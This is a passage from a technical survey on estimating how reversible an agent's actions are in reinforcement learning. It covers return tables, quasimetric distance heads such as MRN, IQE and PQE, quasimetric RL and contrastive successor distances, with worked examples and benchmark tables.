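A more direct approach is to wait and see whether the agent comes back. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, keep a table Φ(s, a) with one entry for each action in each state. After every transition, the algorithm notes the state s, the action a and a deadline K steps later. If the agent is back in s by the deadline, the outcome y is 1. If the deadline passes first, y is 0. The algorithm then moves the entry slightly towards the outcome:

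$$\Phi(s, a) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_\Phi)\,\Phi(s, a) + \alpha_\Phi\, y,$$

where $\alpha_\Phi$ is a small learning rate. The entry settles near the probability that the agent returns within K steps under its current behaviour. The agent learns from the reduced reward $r' = r - \lambda(1 - \Phi(s, a))$, so actions that it rarely undoes cost up to λ extra.

The algorithm also returns the agent to its previous state when an outcome looks about three times worse than the agent's current estimate. This rollback is not one of the agent's actions, so the method needs a simulator or another external way to restore the state.

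Sorstkins and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds over 100,000 episodes each. In CliffWalking, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step, and stepping off the cliff brings a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start. In Taxi, the agent drives a passenger to a destination and receives a penalty of 10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place. The baseline is Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state.

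| Agent | CliffWalking score | Falls per episode | Taxi score | Illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| With the return table only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| With rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The return table made both agents slightly worse, and all of the improvement came from the rollback. Much of that improvement comes from how the steps were scored. In CliffWalking, the Q-learning agent averaged 181.06 steps and 2.209 falls, each with an extra penalty of 99, for a total penalty of 399.8. The full method averaged 182.89 steps with 3.44 rollbacks, and its score of −179.8 works out only if the rolled-back steps carried no penalty. The agent didn't reach the goal any faster, and its score rose because the simulator cancelled the falls and their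 penalties. In Taxi, the full method made 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions under Q-learning, so the agent seems to have kept trying them.

Sorstkins and colleagues attribute the return table's poor performance to the frequent resets in these worlds and to actions that leave the state unchanged. Another likely reason is that an agent that walks straight to its goal does not return to any state on the way, so every step of a good route gets the outcome 0 and a penalty. The benchmarks are also a weak test of whether a return table can detect an irreversible step, because an agent that falls in CliffWalking can walk back from the start to where it was, and an illegal action in Taxi changes nothing that would need undoing.

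### Short windows and one-way habits

The ordered comparator, the precedence estimate and the return table all depend on how much time is allowed for a return. On the ledge, for example, an agent that picks uniformly at random among its available moves can return from C to B in ten steps only if it chooses correctly between two moves nine times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

| Estimate for the way back from C to B | Without stairs | With stairs |
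|---|---|---|
| Symmetric labels, k = 5 | close | close |
| Ordered comparator, k = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Return table, K = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Return table, K = 10 | 0 | 1/512 |
| Precedence without a window, very long recording | 0 | 1/2 |

With k = 5, the ordered comparator cannot distinguish a ten-step return from no return. Waiting ten steps would help in principle, but the agent would have to drop from the ledge hundreds of times before the difference appeared in the table. An agent that drops near the end of an episode may also run out of time to climb the stairs, which looks the same as having no stairs.

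Precedence without a window separates the two worlds if the recording is long enough. In the world with stairs, the agent visits B and C repeatedly, and each comes after the other equally often, so the pair scores 1/2. But the step between A and B also scores 1/2 there, so the estimate shows that a way back exists but not whether it takes one step or ten. A designer who also wants to know the number of steps has to train comparators for several values of k, or a network that outputs the number directly.

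The other error comes from the agent's habits, and no choice of window can fix it. Suppose a corridor is open in both directions but the agent only walks forward. Every recorded pair is in the same order, so the ordered comparator and the precedence estimate both give the way back a score of 0, as they do for a cliff. The problem remains if the agent occasionally steps back. If it does so one time in ten and otherwise steps forward, a tenth of the crossings between neighbouring positions go backwards, and with k = 1 the way back scores 0.1. The threshold of 0.2 from the grass field would reject it, although a single step would undo the move.

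*There Is No Turning Back* acknowledges this weakness. The method assumes that the agent's policy keeps changing as it learns, and that the training reward includes a bonus for acting somewhat randomly. Both help, but an agent that gets better at its task usually wanders less, so its recent recordings contain fewer returns. Keeping recordings from early in training would preserve some examples of returns.

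Symmetric labels treat every observed step as one that the agent can undo, which is true in a corridor but false at a cliff. Ordered labels treat any return that the agent has never made as impossible, so they classify the cliff correctly but wrongly mark a corridor as irreversible if the agent has only crossed it one way. For a safety check, a false alarm in a corridor makes the agent somewhat less efficient, while a missed cliff may end the task.

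A person can supply the information about reversibility that recordings lack. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) call a state irreversible if the agent cannot get back from it to its starting states, and they let the learning algorithm ask a person whether a given state is irreversible. Every state after the first irreversible one in a recording is also irreversible, so the algorithm can find the first one by asking about the middle state, discarding the half that the answer settles, and repeating. This takes about ten questions for a recording of 1,000 states. The answers don't depend on how the agent usually moves, so a corridor that it has only walked forwards still counts as reversible.

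Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy never needs to leave the region from which the agent can return. This assumption fails on the ledge without stairs when the goal is at D, because the drop is the only route there. Their method would penalize the agent for taking the drop.

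## Distance functions that differ by direction

An ordered comparator scores each pair of states separately, so its scores for different pairs may be inconsistent. Minimum step counts always satisfy the triangle inequality. If going from C to D takes one step and going from D to A takes eight, then going from C to A takes at most nine, even if no recording contains the whole trip. A learned quasimetric gives this bound without training on the trip.

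One approach is to train an ordinary network and penalize it for violating the triangle inequality. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) object in *An Inductive Bias for Distances* that this penalty can require a lot of computation and doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy the inequality. The number of constraints also grows with the cube of the number of states, so 1,000 states give about a billion constraints. The methods below use formulas that always satisfy the inequality.

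### Building in the triangle inequality

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) describes the usual design, in which an encoder embeds each state and a head computes a distance from two embeddings. If the head satisfies the triangle inequality for all possible embeddings, the distances between states satisfy it too, whatever the encoder does. As *NFTR* (2026) points out, the inequality therefore holds before any training. It doesn't guarantee that the distances are correct, since a head that outputs zero for every pair also satisfies it.

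Most of these heads grow out of one small function, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0). For single numbers x and y, let the cost of going from x to y be ReLU(y − x). Going up from 0 to 3 costs 3, and going back down costs nothing. A detour through y never makes the trip cheaper, because

$$\text{ReLU}(z - x) = \max\big((z - y) + (y - x),\, 0\big) \le \text{ReLU}(y - x) + \text{ReLU}(z - y).$$

Sums, averages and maxima of these one-way distances also obey the triangle inequality, so a designer can compute a one-way distance for each coordinate of the embedding and combine the results.

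These heads always assign distance zero from a state to itself, but they can also assign distance zero between two different states, as the free descent shows. Much of the literature still calls them quasimetrics.

### Three heads worked by hand

From the embedding x = (0, 1, 3, 0) to the embedding y = (2, 5, 2, 2), the coordinates change by +2, +4, −1 and +2.

**Summed ReLU.** Hu uses the simplest combination in Sense, a method for training the encoder of a world model:

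$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(y_i - x_i).$$

The distance sums only the increases in the coordinates, so it is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 from x to y and 1 from y to x.

**Metric residual network (MRN).** Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, add a one-way term to an ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(x \to y) = \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(y) \rVert_2 + \max_i \text{ReLU}(h_i(x) - h_i(y)).$$

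Here φ and h are learned networks. For the example, let φ(x) = x and h(x) = −x, so the second term is the largest rise. The straight-line distance is √(4 + 16 + 1 + 4) = 5 in both directions. The largest rise is 4 on the way out and 1 on the way back, so the total distance is 5 + 4 = 9 out and 5 + 1 = 6 back.

Liu and colleagues expect the symmetric term to speed up learning and the one-way term to make the result accurate. They tested this on a square where an agent moves freely in one region and can never move down in the rest. After training on 20 pairs of points, the symmetric term alone fitted the shortest-path lengths poorly. The full formula did better, and its error shrank as the free region grew and the distances became more symmetric. Bai and Xiong (2026) use the formula in *Progress-JEPA* to score plans inside a world model.

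**Interval quasimetric embedding (IQE).** This head arranges the embedding in rows. Each coordinate that rises marks out an interval on the number line, from its old value to its new one. The cost of a row is the total length its intervals cover, with any overlap counted once:

$$d_i(x \to y) = \Big| \bigcup_j \,[x_{ij},\ \max(x_{ij}, y_{ij})] \Big|.$$

Each row has two coordinates. In the first row, they give the intervals [0, 2] and [1, 5], which together cover a length of 5. In the second row, one coordinate decreases and adds nothing, while the other covers [0, 2]. The distance is the sum over rows, which is 7, and the distance in the reverse direction is 1. The triangle inequality holds because any point between $x_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}$ lies either between $x_{ij}$ and $y_{ij}$ or between $y_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}$, so going through $y$ covers at least as much of the line as going directly from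 $x$ to $z$.

A second version, IQE-maxmean, replaces the sum with a weighted average of the largest and the mean row values. If every row has only one coordinate, the sum version becomes the summed ReLU, and the maxmean version becomes the head that Steccanella and colleagues propose, a weighted average of the largest and the mean one-way change.

| Head | x → y | y → x |
|---|---|---|
| Summed ReLU | 8 | 1 |
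| MRN | 9 | 6 |
| IQE, sum of rows | 7 | 1 |
| IQE-maxmean, equal weights | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| Largest and mean change, equal weights | 3 | 0.625 |

The encoder adapts to the head it is trained with, so the patterns of distances a head can produce matter more than the size of these numbers.

### Deep Norm, Wide Norm and Poisson embeddings

Pitis and colleagues apply a function f to the difference between two embeddings. Suppose that f is convex and that doubling its input doubles its output. Then

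$$f(a + b) = 2 f\!\left(\tfrac{a + b}{2}\right) \le f(a) + f(b),$$

which is the triangle inequality if a is the difference from x to y and b the difference from y to z. Deep Norm gets such a function from a network of several layers, with no bias terms and no negative weights on the outputs of earlier layers. Wide Norm places the positive and negative parts of the difference side by side, applies several norms with non-negative weights, and combines the results with a maximum and a mean.

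Poisson quasimetric embeddings (PQE) also sum over rows, but each row has a ceiling:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \alpha_i \Big(1 - \exp\big(-\textstyle\sum_j \text{ReLU}(x_{ij} - y_{ij})\big)\Big).$$

The distance is always less than the sum of the weights $\alpha_i$. Near that bound, even a large change in the embedding barely changes the distance, so training slows down. IQE was designed to remove this bound.

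Two of the original designs did not fully satisfy their guarantee. According to *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, Deep Norm could output negative numbers, and MRN squared its straight-line distance, which breaks the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Adding a final ReLU fixes Deep Norm, and removing the square, as in the formula above, fixes MRN.

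### Infinite distances and exact fits

A return distance can be infinite, but the head computes a finite number from finite embeddings, so it needs a cap L. The capped distance min(d, L) still obeys the triangle inequality, so a head can in principle fit it. In the ledge world without stairs, a cap of 50 sets every return distance from the ground to the platform to 50. A 60-step return would also be set to 50, so the cap must exceed the length of any return the designer wants to recognize.

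Once all distances are finite, a head with a maximum can fit any world with finitely many states exactly. Give each state x one coordinate for every state z, equal to the distance from x to z. Then

$$\max_z \text{ReLU}\big(d(x \to z) - d(y \to z)\big) = d(x \to y).$$

By the triangle inequality, no term on the left can exceed d(x → y), and the term with z = y equals it. MRN can use this construction by setting its symmetric term to zero, and IQE-maxmean can use it by putting all the weight on the maximum. The construction needs one coordinate per state, so it shows what is possible but isn't a practical method.

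For continuous worlds, Liu and colleagues prove that MRN can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a compact set as closely as desired, given enough functions $h_i$. The IQE paper extends the result to IQE-maxmean, Deep Norm and Wide Norm. Its guarantee for the sum version of IQE is weaker, because the fit may be off by a factor that grows with the number of states.

### One height per state

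The summed ReLU has no such guarantee. For any number a, ReLU(a) = (|a| + a)/2. Applying this to every coordinate gives

$$d(x \to y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - x \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(y) - H(x)\big), \qquad H(z) = \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is half the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) and is the same in both directions. The second depends on a single number per state, which Hu calls the state's height. In the example above, the L1 distance is 9 and the heights are 4 and 11, so the formula gives 4.5 + 3.5 = 8 on the way out and 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 on the way back.

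All the asymmetry therefore comes from the heights:

$$d(x \to y) - d(y \to x) = H(y) - H(x).$$

The height differences cancel around any loop, so the total distance around it must be the same in both directions. Deza, Grishukhin and Deza (2012) study distances with this property in *Cones of weighted quasi-metrics, weighted quasi-hypermetrics and of oriented cuts* and show that if it holds for every loop of three states, it holds for every loop.

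A one-way ring fails the check. Suppose an agent can move only from P to Q, from Q to R and from R to P. Going from P to Q takes one step, but returning takes two, because the agent has to go through R. The height must therefore change by 1 − 2 = −1 from P to Q, and likewise on the other two moves. It would fall by 3 over a full lap, but the lap ends back at P, where the height must be the same as at the start, so no embedding of any size can satisfy this.

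The true total is 3 going forwards and 6 going backwards, but the summed ReLU must give the same total both ways. The fit with the smallest worst error sets every distance to 1.5, so it doesn't distinguish the two directions. On a ring of 100 states, where each step has a return distance of 99, the best fit by the same measure puts neighbouring states 50 apart both ways. If training holds every forward step at 1, the return distances must also average 1, so on average the steps look as easy to undo as to make.

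Taking the largest fall avoids this problem. The exact construction gives P the coordinates (0, 1, 2), Q (2, 0, 1) and R (1, 2, 0). From P to Q the coordinates change by +2, −1 and −1, so the largest fall is 1. From Q to P the largest fall is 2. Adding up the falls instead gives 2 in both directions.

The sum version of IQE can also represent the ring, because it counts overlapping intervals once. The following embedding has three rows of two numbers for each state:

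| State | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Q | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

From P to Q, only the second row rises. Both of its coordinates cover the interval from 0 to 1, and the overlap is counted once, so the distance is 1. From Q to P, one coordinate rises in the first row and one in the third, so the distance is 2. The other two steps work the same way. The summed ReLU would count the overlap twice and again give 2 in both directions.

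The summed ReLU can fail even when the agent can undo every step. Suppose two halls each connect to the same three rooms by a single step, with no other connections. The two halls are then two steps apart, as are any two rooms. The heights are all equal here, so an exact fit would require L1 distances of exactly twice the step counts. However the five places are arranged on a number line, any cut of the line separates at least as many hall–room pairs as pairs of the same kind. In any L1 distance, the six hall–room distances must therefore add up to at least as much as the other four. The step counts add up to 6 for the hall–room pairs and 8 for the others, so an exact fit is impossible.

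### When a height is enough

The ring argument does not apply to irreversible transitions, because an irreversible transition is never part of a loop. If it were, the rest of the loop would be a way back.

In the ledge world without stairs, states A, B, C and D have p values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The platform states A and B have the embedding (p, −p, L), and the ground states C and D have the embedding (p, −p, 0). The first two coordinates together contribute the difference in p in either direction. The third adds L on the way up and nothing on the way down. The embedding reproduces every finite distance exactly, and the distance from C back to B is L + 1, where the designer can make L as large as they like.

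A similar construction works for reachability in any finite world. For every state z, add a coordinate that is L for the states from which the agent can reach z, and 0 for all others. The distance from x to y is then L times the number of states that are reachable from y but not from x. If the agent can get from x to y, it can also reach every state that is reachable from y, so the distance is zero. If it can't, y itself is one of the states counted, so the distance is at least L. The summed ReLU can therefore separate possible trips from impossible ones by any margin. Hu argues that the restriction to heights is the right one for irreversibility, and this is correct when the question is only whether the agent can make the trip.

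Adding the staircase changes the result, because the drop from B to C is now part of a loop. Suppose every two-way step has a distance of 1 in each direction. All the states along the stairs, including B and C at the ends, then have the same height. The distance from C back to B must therefore equal the distance of the drop, so it is 1 instead of 10. A staircase of 1,000 steps would give the same result.

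The encoder can avoid this only by distorting distances along the route. To represent the true difference of 9 between the drop and its return, it would have to make the ten two-way steps from C round to B an average of 0.9 longer going up than going down. CliffWalking has the same structure, since an agent that falls can walk back. The summed ReLU therefore suits a designer who wants to detect only permanent changes. It is a poor choice for ranking finite return distances, such as when flagging a step that takes 1,000 others to undo.

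### Comparisons on graphs and in mazes

*Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* compared the heads in 2022 on a graph of 685,230 web pages with 7.6 million links. Links are one-way, so many pages have no route back. The networks trained on 2.5 million pairs, and the target for a distance d was $0.9^d$, which is zero for an unreachable page. The table shows results on pairs not used in training, with the repaired versions of Deep Norm and MRN.

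| Model | Average error on reachable pairs, in links | Average output for unreachable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| IQE, sum | 1.30 | 118 |
| IQE-maxmean | 1.33 | 90 |
| PQE, better version | 1.66 | 71 |
| Wide Norm | 1.77 | 125 |
| Deep Norm | 2.04 | 120 |
| Ordinary network | 2.12 | 60 |
| MRN | 2.51 | 130 |
| Best symmetric metric | 7.54 | 54 |

Letting the distance depend on direction had by far the largest effect. The choice among directional heads mattered less, and the ordinary network had a smaller error than MRN on reachable pairs. Penalizing the network for breaking the triangle inequality did not reduce that error. Taking the dot product of two separate encoders' outputs had restored the comparator's accuracy in episodic curiosity, but here it gave errors of around 10¹¹ links.

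The last column is a weaker measure of quality than it seems. Since $0.9^{54}$ is already about 0.003, raising an unreachable pair's distance from 54 to 130 barely improves a network's fit to the training target.

The comparison did not include the summed ReLU, but it varied the number of coordinates per row in IQE. Longer rows generally gave a better fit. Shorter rows, which bring the sum version closer to the summed ReLU, often gave larger outputs for unreachable pairs and a worse fit elsewhere. We would expect this pattern from the height argument.

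The ranking changed in a small grid world with one-way doors, where an agent used the learned distances to pick its moves. IQE-maxmean did much better there than the sum version, and with enough data only the repaired Deep Norm matched it. The paper suggests this may be because the maximum leads to larger, more cautious distances. Another possible reason is that one-way doors create the kind of loops that a maximum can represent exactly.

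Steccanella and colleagues compared three heads in CliffWalking, where they could compute the true distances. Their head, which averages the largest and mean change, tracked those distances better than Wide Norm or IQE under both training methods. The margin was small under one method, and CliffWalking is a single small environment, so the result mainly shows that a simple head can be enough.

They also tested the effect of changing only the head, by replacing the symmetric L1 distance in PlanDist, an older method, with their directional head and keeping the training objective the same. In a large maze, planning success rose from 76% to 99% with recordings of long trips, but fell from 45% to 17% with recordings of short trips that the planner had to piece together. The same pattern held in a medium and a giant maze.

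This qualifies an earlier finding in Steccanella and Jonsson's *Asymmetric Norms to Approximate the Minimum Action Distance* that directional distances do about as well as symmetric ones in symmetric worlds. A likely explanation is that an agent in these mazes can usually go back the way it came, which the symmetric distance assumes but a directional one has to learn.

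## Learning the return distance from recorded behaviour

A quasimetric head makes a network's distances consistent with one another, but not necessarily correct. The network has to learn the correct values from training data, which are usually recordings of an agent moving around, without labels for how far apart the states are or which steps are irreversible.

Two families of methods can learn distances from such data. Quasimetric reinforcement learning keeps every recorded step at length 1 or less and pushes all other pairs of states as far apart as it can. Contrastive methods make the distance from x to y small if y often came after x in the recordings. Both assign a long return distance to a cliff that no recording climbs. Their distances can differ greatly for a return that the agent rarely makes or that depends on luck.

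### Holding steps short and pushing states apart

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* introduced quasimetric reinforcement learning, or QRL. Consecutive states s and s' from a recording are one step apart, so the distance from s to s' should be at most 1. Random pairs x and y carry no such limit, and training makes their distances as large as possible:

$$\max_d\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\phi(d(x \to y))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\text{ReLU}(d(s \to s') - 1)^2\big] \le \epsilon^2.$$

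Here φ is an increasing function and ε is a small tolerance. If steps have different costs, each step's cost replaces the 1.

The paper compares QRL to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects move apart until the shortest chain is taut, so the gap equals that chain's length. The recorded steps are the links, and the triangle inequality keeps the gap from exceeding the length of any chain. A recorded step, unlike a real link, limits the distance in only one direction.

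Ordinary Q-learning improves its estimates gradually, and the intermediate estimates describe agents that don't yet act optimally. The distances for such agents need not obey the triangle inequality, so a quasimetric network may be unable to represent them. QRL avoids this problem by searching directly for the final distances.

### Why a region without exits gets the cap

In a deterministic world where all distances are finite, QRL's ideal solution is the true shortest-path distance for the pairs sampled in training. Irreversible steps don't fit this setting, because an unlimited distance would keep growing during training. Chowdhury and colleagues add a cap L and work out the solution to the capped objective.

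Let n(x → y) be the fewest recorded steps that lead from x to y. The steps may come from different recordings, and n is infinite if no chain of recorded steps goes from x to y. Their Proposition 1 gives the solution as

$$d_{\text{data}}(x \to y) = \min\big(n(x \to y),\ L\big).$$

The proof assumes that the search covers every quasimetric with values from 0 to L, that no recorded step may be longer than 1, and that φ is strictly increasing.

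1. The function $d_{\text{data}}$ meets the constraints. Joining two chains of recorded steps gives another chain, so n obeys the triangle inequality, and capping all values at L preserves it. Each recorded step is a chain of length 1, so its distance is at most 1.
2. No function that meets the constraints is larger than $d_{\text{data}}$ anywhere. If k recorded steps lead from x to y, each adds at most 1, and the triangle inequality limits the distance to k. If no chain exists, the only limit is L.
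3. Because φ is increasing, no allowed function has a higher average than $d_{\text{data}}$, and a function that is smaller on a pair that training samples has a lower one. Every solution therefore equals $d_{\text{data}}$ on all sampled pairs.

This is almost the earlier description of $d^*$ as the largest function within these limits, except that the limits now come from the steps in the data instead of all possible steps.

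Corollary 1 concerns a region that no recorded step leaves. Every chain that starts inside stays inside, so n is infinite from any state inside to any state outside, and the distance is L. A recorded step into the region still has a forward distance of at most 1. The network can therefore learn without labels that a fall is permanent.

For the recording A, B, A, B, C, D, C, D from the ledge world without stairs, the ideal solution gives the drop from B to C a forward distance of 1 and a return distance of L. In the world with stairs, suppose one agent is recorded climbing the lower half and a different agent is recorded climbing the upper half and walking to B. Their recorded steps join into one chain, so the return distance from C to B is 10, although no agent made the whole trip. A return table would record this return only if one agent had completed the whole trip within the deadline.

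A trained network differs from this solution by two approximations. Separate recordings rarely contain the same embedding, so the chains join only if the network treats similar states as one. This can help on tasks such as MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* trained QRL on recordings of random driving and tested it on nine goals. QRL scored 85.6, where 100 is the score with full knowledge of the dynamics. A reference agent limited to the recorded transitions scored 75.9, so the network must have filled some gaps correctly. Treating similar states as one could also create a false return path between two states that merely look alike.

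The other approximation is the constraint, which limits the average squared excess rather than the excess of each step. Suppose ε is 0.1, the cap is 50, and one recorded step in a million is a return. Leaving that step's distance at 50 adds 49²/10⁶ ≈ 0.0024 to the average, and the constraint allows 0.01. Training may therefore fail to learn a real return if it is rare enough.

Chowdhury and colleagues address a related problem. Their planner measures distances from predicted embeddings, which differ slightly from the real ones, and a network trained only on real embeddings can estimate that small difference as several steps. They therefore constrain the distance between an embedding and a slightly noisy copy to be below a small δ in both directions. By the triangle inequality, the noise then changes the distance to any goal by at most δ.

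### Scoring the states that come later

A contrastive method takes a starting state s, a later state from the same recording, and states from elsewhere, and trains a network to give the true later state the highest score. With enough data, the best score f(s, g) is the logarithm of the ratio of how often g follows s to how often g appears overall, plus an offset.

This score is not a distance, since a state's score with itself isn't zero. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, show that a subtraction fixes it. Choose a future time at random, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ for k steps ahead, where γ is a little below 1. Let $p_\gamma(g \mid s)$ be the probability that an agent starting at s is at g at that time. The successor distance is

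$$d_{SD}(s \to g) = \log \frac{p_\gamma(g \mid g)}{p_\gamma(g \mid s)} = f(g, g) - f(s, g).$$

The second equality holds if the offset in f doesn't depend on the starting state. The frequency of g in the data then cancels as well.

The formula becomes easier to read in terms of H, the number of steps until the agent first reaches g. Once it arrives, its future is the same as if it had started there, so $p_\gamma(g \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^H]\, p_\gamma(g \mid g)$ and

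$$d_{SD}(s \to g) = -\log \mathbb{E}[\gamma^H].$$

If the agent always takes T steps to reach g, the distance is T log(1/γ). With γ = 0.99, each certain step contributes about 0.01005, so dividing any successor distance by this number gives the equivalent number of certain steps. If the agent never reaches g, $\gamma^H$ is zero and the distance is infinite. Infinity is the correct return distance for an irreversible step, although Myers and colleagues list infinite distances among the limitations of their method.

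The triangle inequality holds even when outcomes are random. An agent that goes to a waypoint w and then on to g first reaches g no later than the end of the second leg. So $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^H]$ for reaching g from the start is at least the product of the values for the two legs. Taking the negative logarithm reverses the inequality and turns the product into a sum.

Two training procedures build this into a quasimetric network. The one-step version writes the score as c(g) − d(s → g), trains both parts together and then discards c. The two-step version trains an ordinary contrastive score, applies the subtraction, and fits a quasimetric network to the result. For pairs from the same recording, the network's distance may not exceed the contrastive estimate. For other pairs, training penalizes distances below the estimate. This resembles how QRL keeps steps short and distances long.

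In a two-dimensional test where all the recordings ran in fixed directions, the resulting agent reached about 80% of random goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. In the hardest maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the one-step version succeeded 74.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for QRL and 54.1% for contrastive learning without the quasimetric network. These tests only measure how well an agent reaches goals, so a method can do well on them and still give poor return distances for the states an agent should avoid.

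### How Sense pushes the return distance up

Hu applies a contrastive loss directly to a directional distance. A batch has B pairs, each with a state $x_b$ and a state $y_b$ from later in the same recording, and the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{-d(x_b \to y_b)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} e^{-d(x_b \to y_k)}}.$$

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the true later state among all candidates in the batch. Let $p_k$ be the probability it assigns to candidate $k$. Differentiating the loss shows that each training step lowers the distance to the true state, candidate $b$, with strength $1 - p_b$ and raises the distance to every other candidate $k$ with strength $p_k$.

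Recordings that pass through B often continue down the drop to C, so C is often the true state for B and the forward distance shrinks. Without stairs, no recording gets from C back to B, so B appears only as a wrong candidate for C, and each appearance pushes the return distance up. A and B are each sometimes the true state for the other, which keeps both distances between them small.

The push weakens as the distance grows, because $p_k$ shrinks. A return distance under this loss therefore rises more and more slowly and stays finite, and no particular value means that return is impossible. A designer has to choose a threshold or rank the transitions by return distance. Adding the same amount to all distances from one state also leaves the loss unchanged. The return distances of two transitions are measured from different states, so comparing them relies on the head to set a common scale.

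Hu picks the later state uniformly from the rest of the recording, so a return after thirty steps counts as much as a return after one. The distance therefore depends more on how often one state follows another than on how soon. This makes it better suited to judging whether a transition is irreversible than to estimating how many steps a return takes.

### Between the two families

A contrastive distance reflects how the agent that made the recordings behaved, while QRL finds the shortest path regardless of which agent made them. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), which starts from the contrastive distance and adds constraints that move it towards the distance under the best policy.

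The method treats a state together with a chosen action, written (s, a), as an extra point between s and the next state. It then imposes three conditions:

- Distances obey the triangle inequality, which the network guarantees.
- Choosing an action costs nothing, so d(s → (s, a)) = 0.
- After the choice, the distance averages over the possible outcomes s':

$$e^{-d((s,a) \to g)} = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s' \to g)}\big].$$

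The first two conditions give d(s → g) ≤ d((s, a) → g) for every action a, so the distance from a state can't exceed the distance after the best action, however rarely the recorded agent took it. The distance is therefore optimized over the agent's actions, but the third condition still averages over outcomes that the agent doesn't control, weighted by their probability.

In theory, applying these conditions repeatedly leads to the successor distance of the best policy if the recordings cover every state and action. In practice, training adds the second and third conditions as penalties with weight ζ. Myers and colleagues have no principled way to set ζ, but they choose a larger value when they expect more randomness or more need to join recordings.

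They tested the method on mazes, some with teleporters that move the agent at random. The table gives success rates as percentages. GCIVL is a method that learns goal-reaching values without a quasimetric network.

| Maze | TMD | Successor distance (2024) | Contrastive RL | QRL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point agent, teleporters | 29.3 | 15.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| Four-legged robot, teleporters | 49.6 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 32.0 |
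| Four-legged robot, no teleporters | 37.3 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 18.4 | 18.5 |

QRL scored low with teleporters, as expected of a method that measures distance by the luckiest path. But GCIVL beat TMD in the point maze without a quasimetric network, so coping with chance doesn't require one. The recordings also differ between mazes, and QRL did badly from camera images even without teleporters, so randomness is not its only difficulty.

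### No recorded return is not proof

By Corollary 1, if a region has no exit, the data contain no exit, and the return distance gets the cap. The converse is false, since the data may lack an exit that exists. QRL, like ordered labels, therefore also flags reversible steps when the data don't include the way back.

If a fallen agent had a 1% chance of recovering on each attempt, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. So 300 recorded failures make a recovery chance of 1% or more unlikely, but are only weak evidence against a chance of 0.1%. They are also evidence only about the actions the agent tried. Random pushing could fail 300 times even if a particular sequence of ten moves would succeed.

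Recordings often stop too early to contain the return. In Hu's test worlds, each step after an irreversible event has a 15% chance of ending the episode. If a ten-step way back existed, only about 20% of recordings would be long enough to show it (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197), even if the agent took it immediately. These early endings do no harm in Hu's experiments, where there is no way back. In a world where the agent could return by a staircase, the same rule could end most recordings before the agent finished climbing.

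QRL works better on short recordings than a plain contrastive method does, because each step of the return must appear somewhere in the data, but the steps don't all have to appear in the same recording. Starting some episodes on the stairs would be enough. Starting some at the bottom would also help, since the agent could then look for a way up without first being pushed off the ledge.

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* suggests that an agent should check pairs of states whose estimated distance is small although it has observed no short path between them. This would catch estimates that imply a way back where none exists. It is harder to check whether the estimates have missed a real way back, because the agent must take the step before it can try to return, and if the step is irreversible, the test does the damage. It is safer to use a simulator or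 ask a person who knows the environment.

If a recording continues through a reset, the jump from the bottom of a cliff to the starting position looks like a one-step recovery. Chowdhury and colleagues take consecutive frames only from the same episode, which excludes these jumps.

### Distances that describe the agent's habits

A contrastive distance can accurately reflect the recorded behaviour and still overstate how many steps a return requires. On the staircase, an agent that chooses at random among its available moves needs 100 steps on average to get from C back to B. With γ = 0.99, the successor distance for this agent corresponds to a guaranteed return in about 78 steps. An agent trying to return would need 10.

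A strong habit does more damage. Take the long corridor from before, where the agent steps forward nine times in ten and back once in ten. Let $X = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^H]$ for returning to the position just behind it. The agent either steps back at once or moves forward and must then make up two positions, so

$$X = 0.99\,(0.1 + 0.9 X^2),$$

which gives X ≈ 0.110 and a successor distance of 2.21. That corresponds to 220 certain steps, for a move that one step undoes. A detector using this distance would rank the corridor as much harder to undo than the fall from the ledge with stairs.

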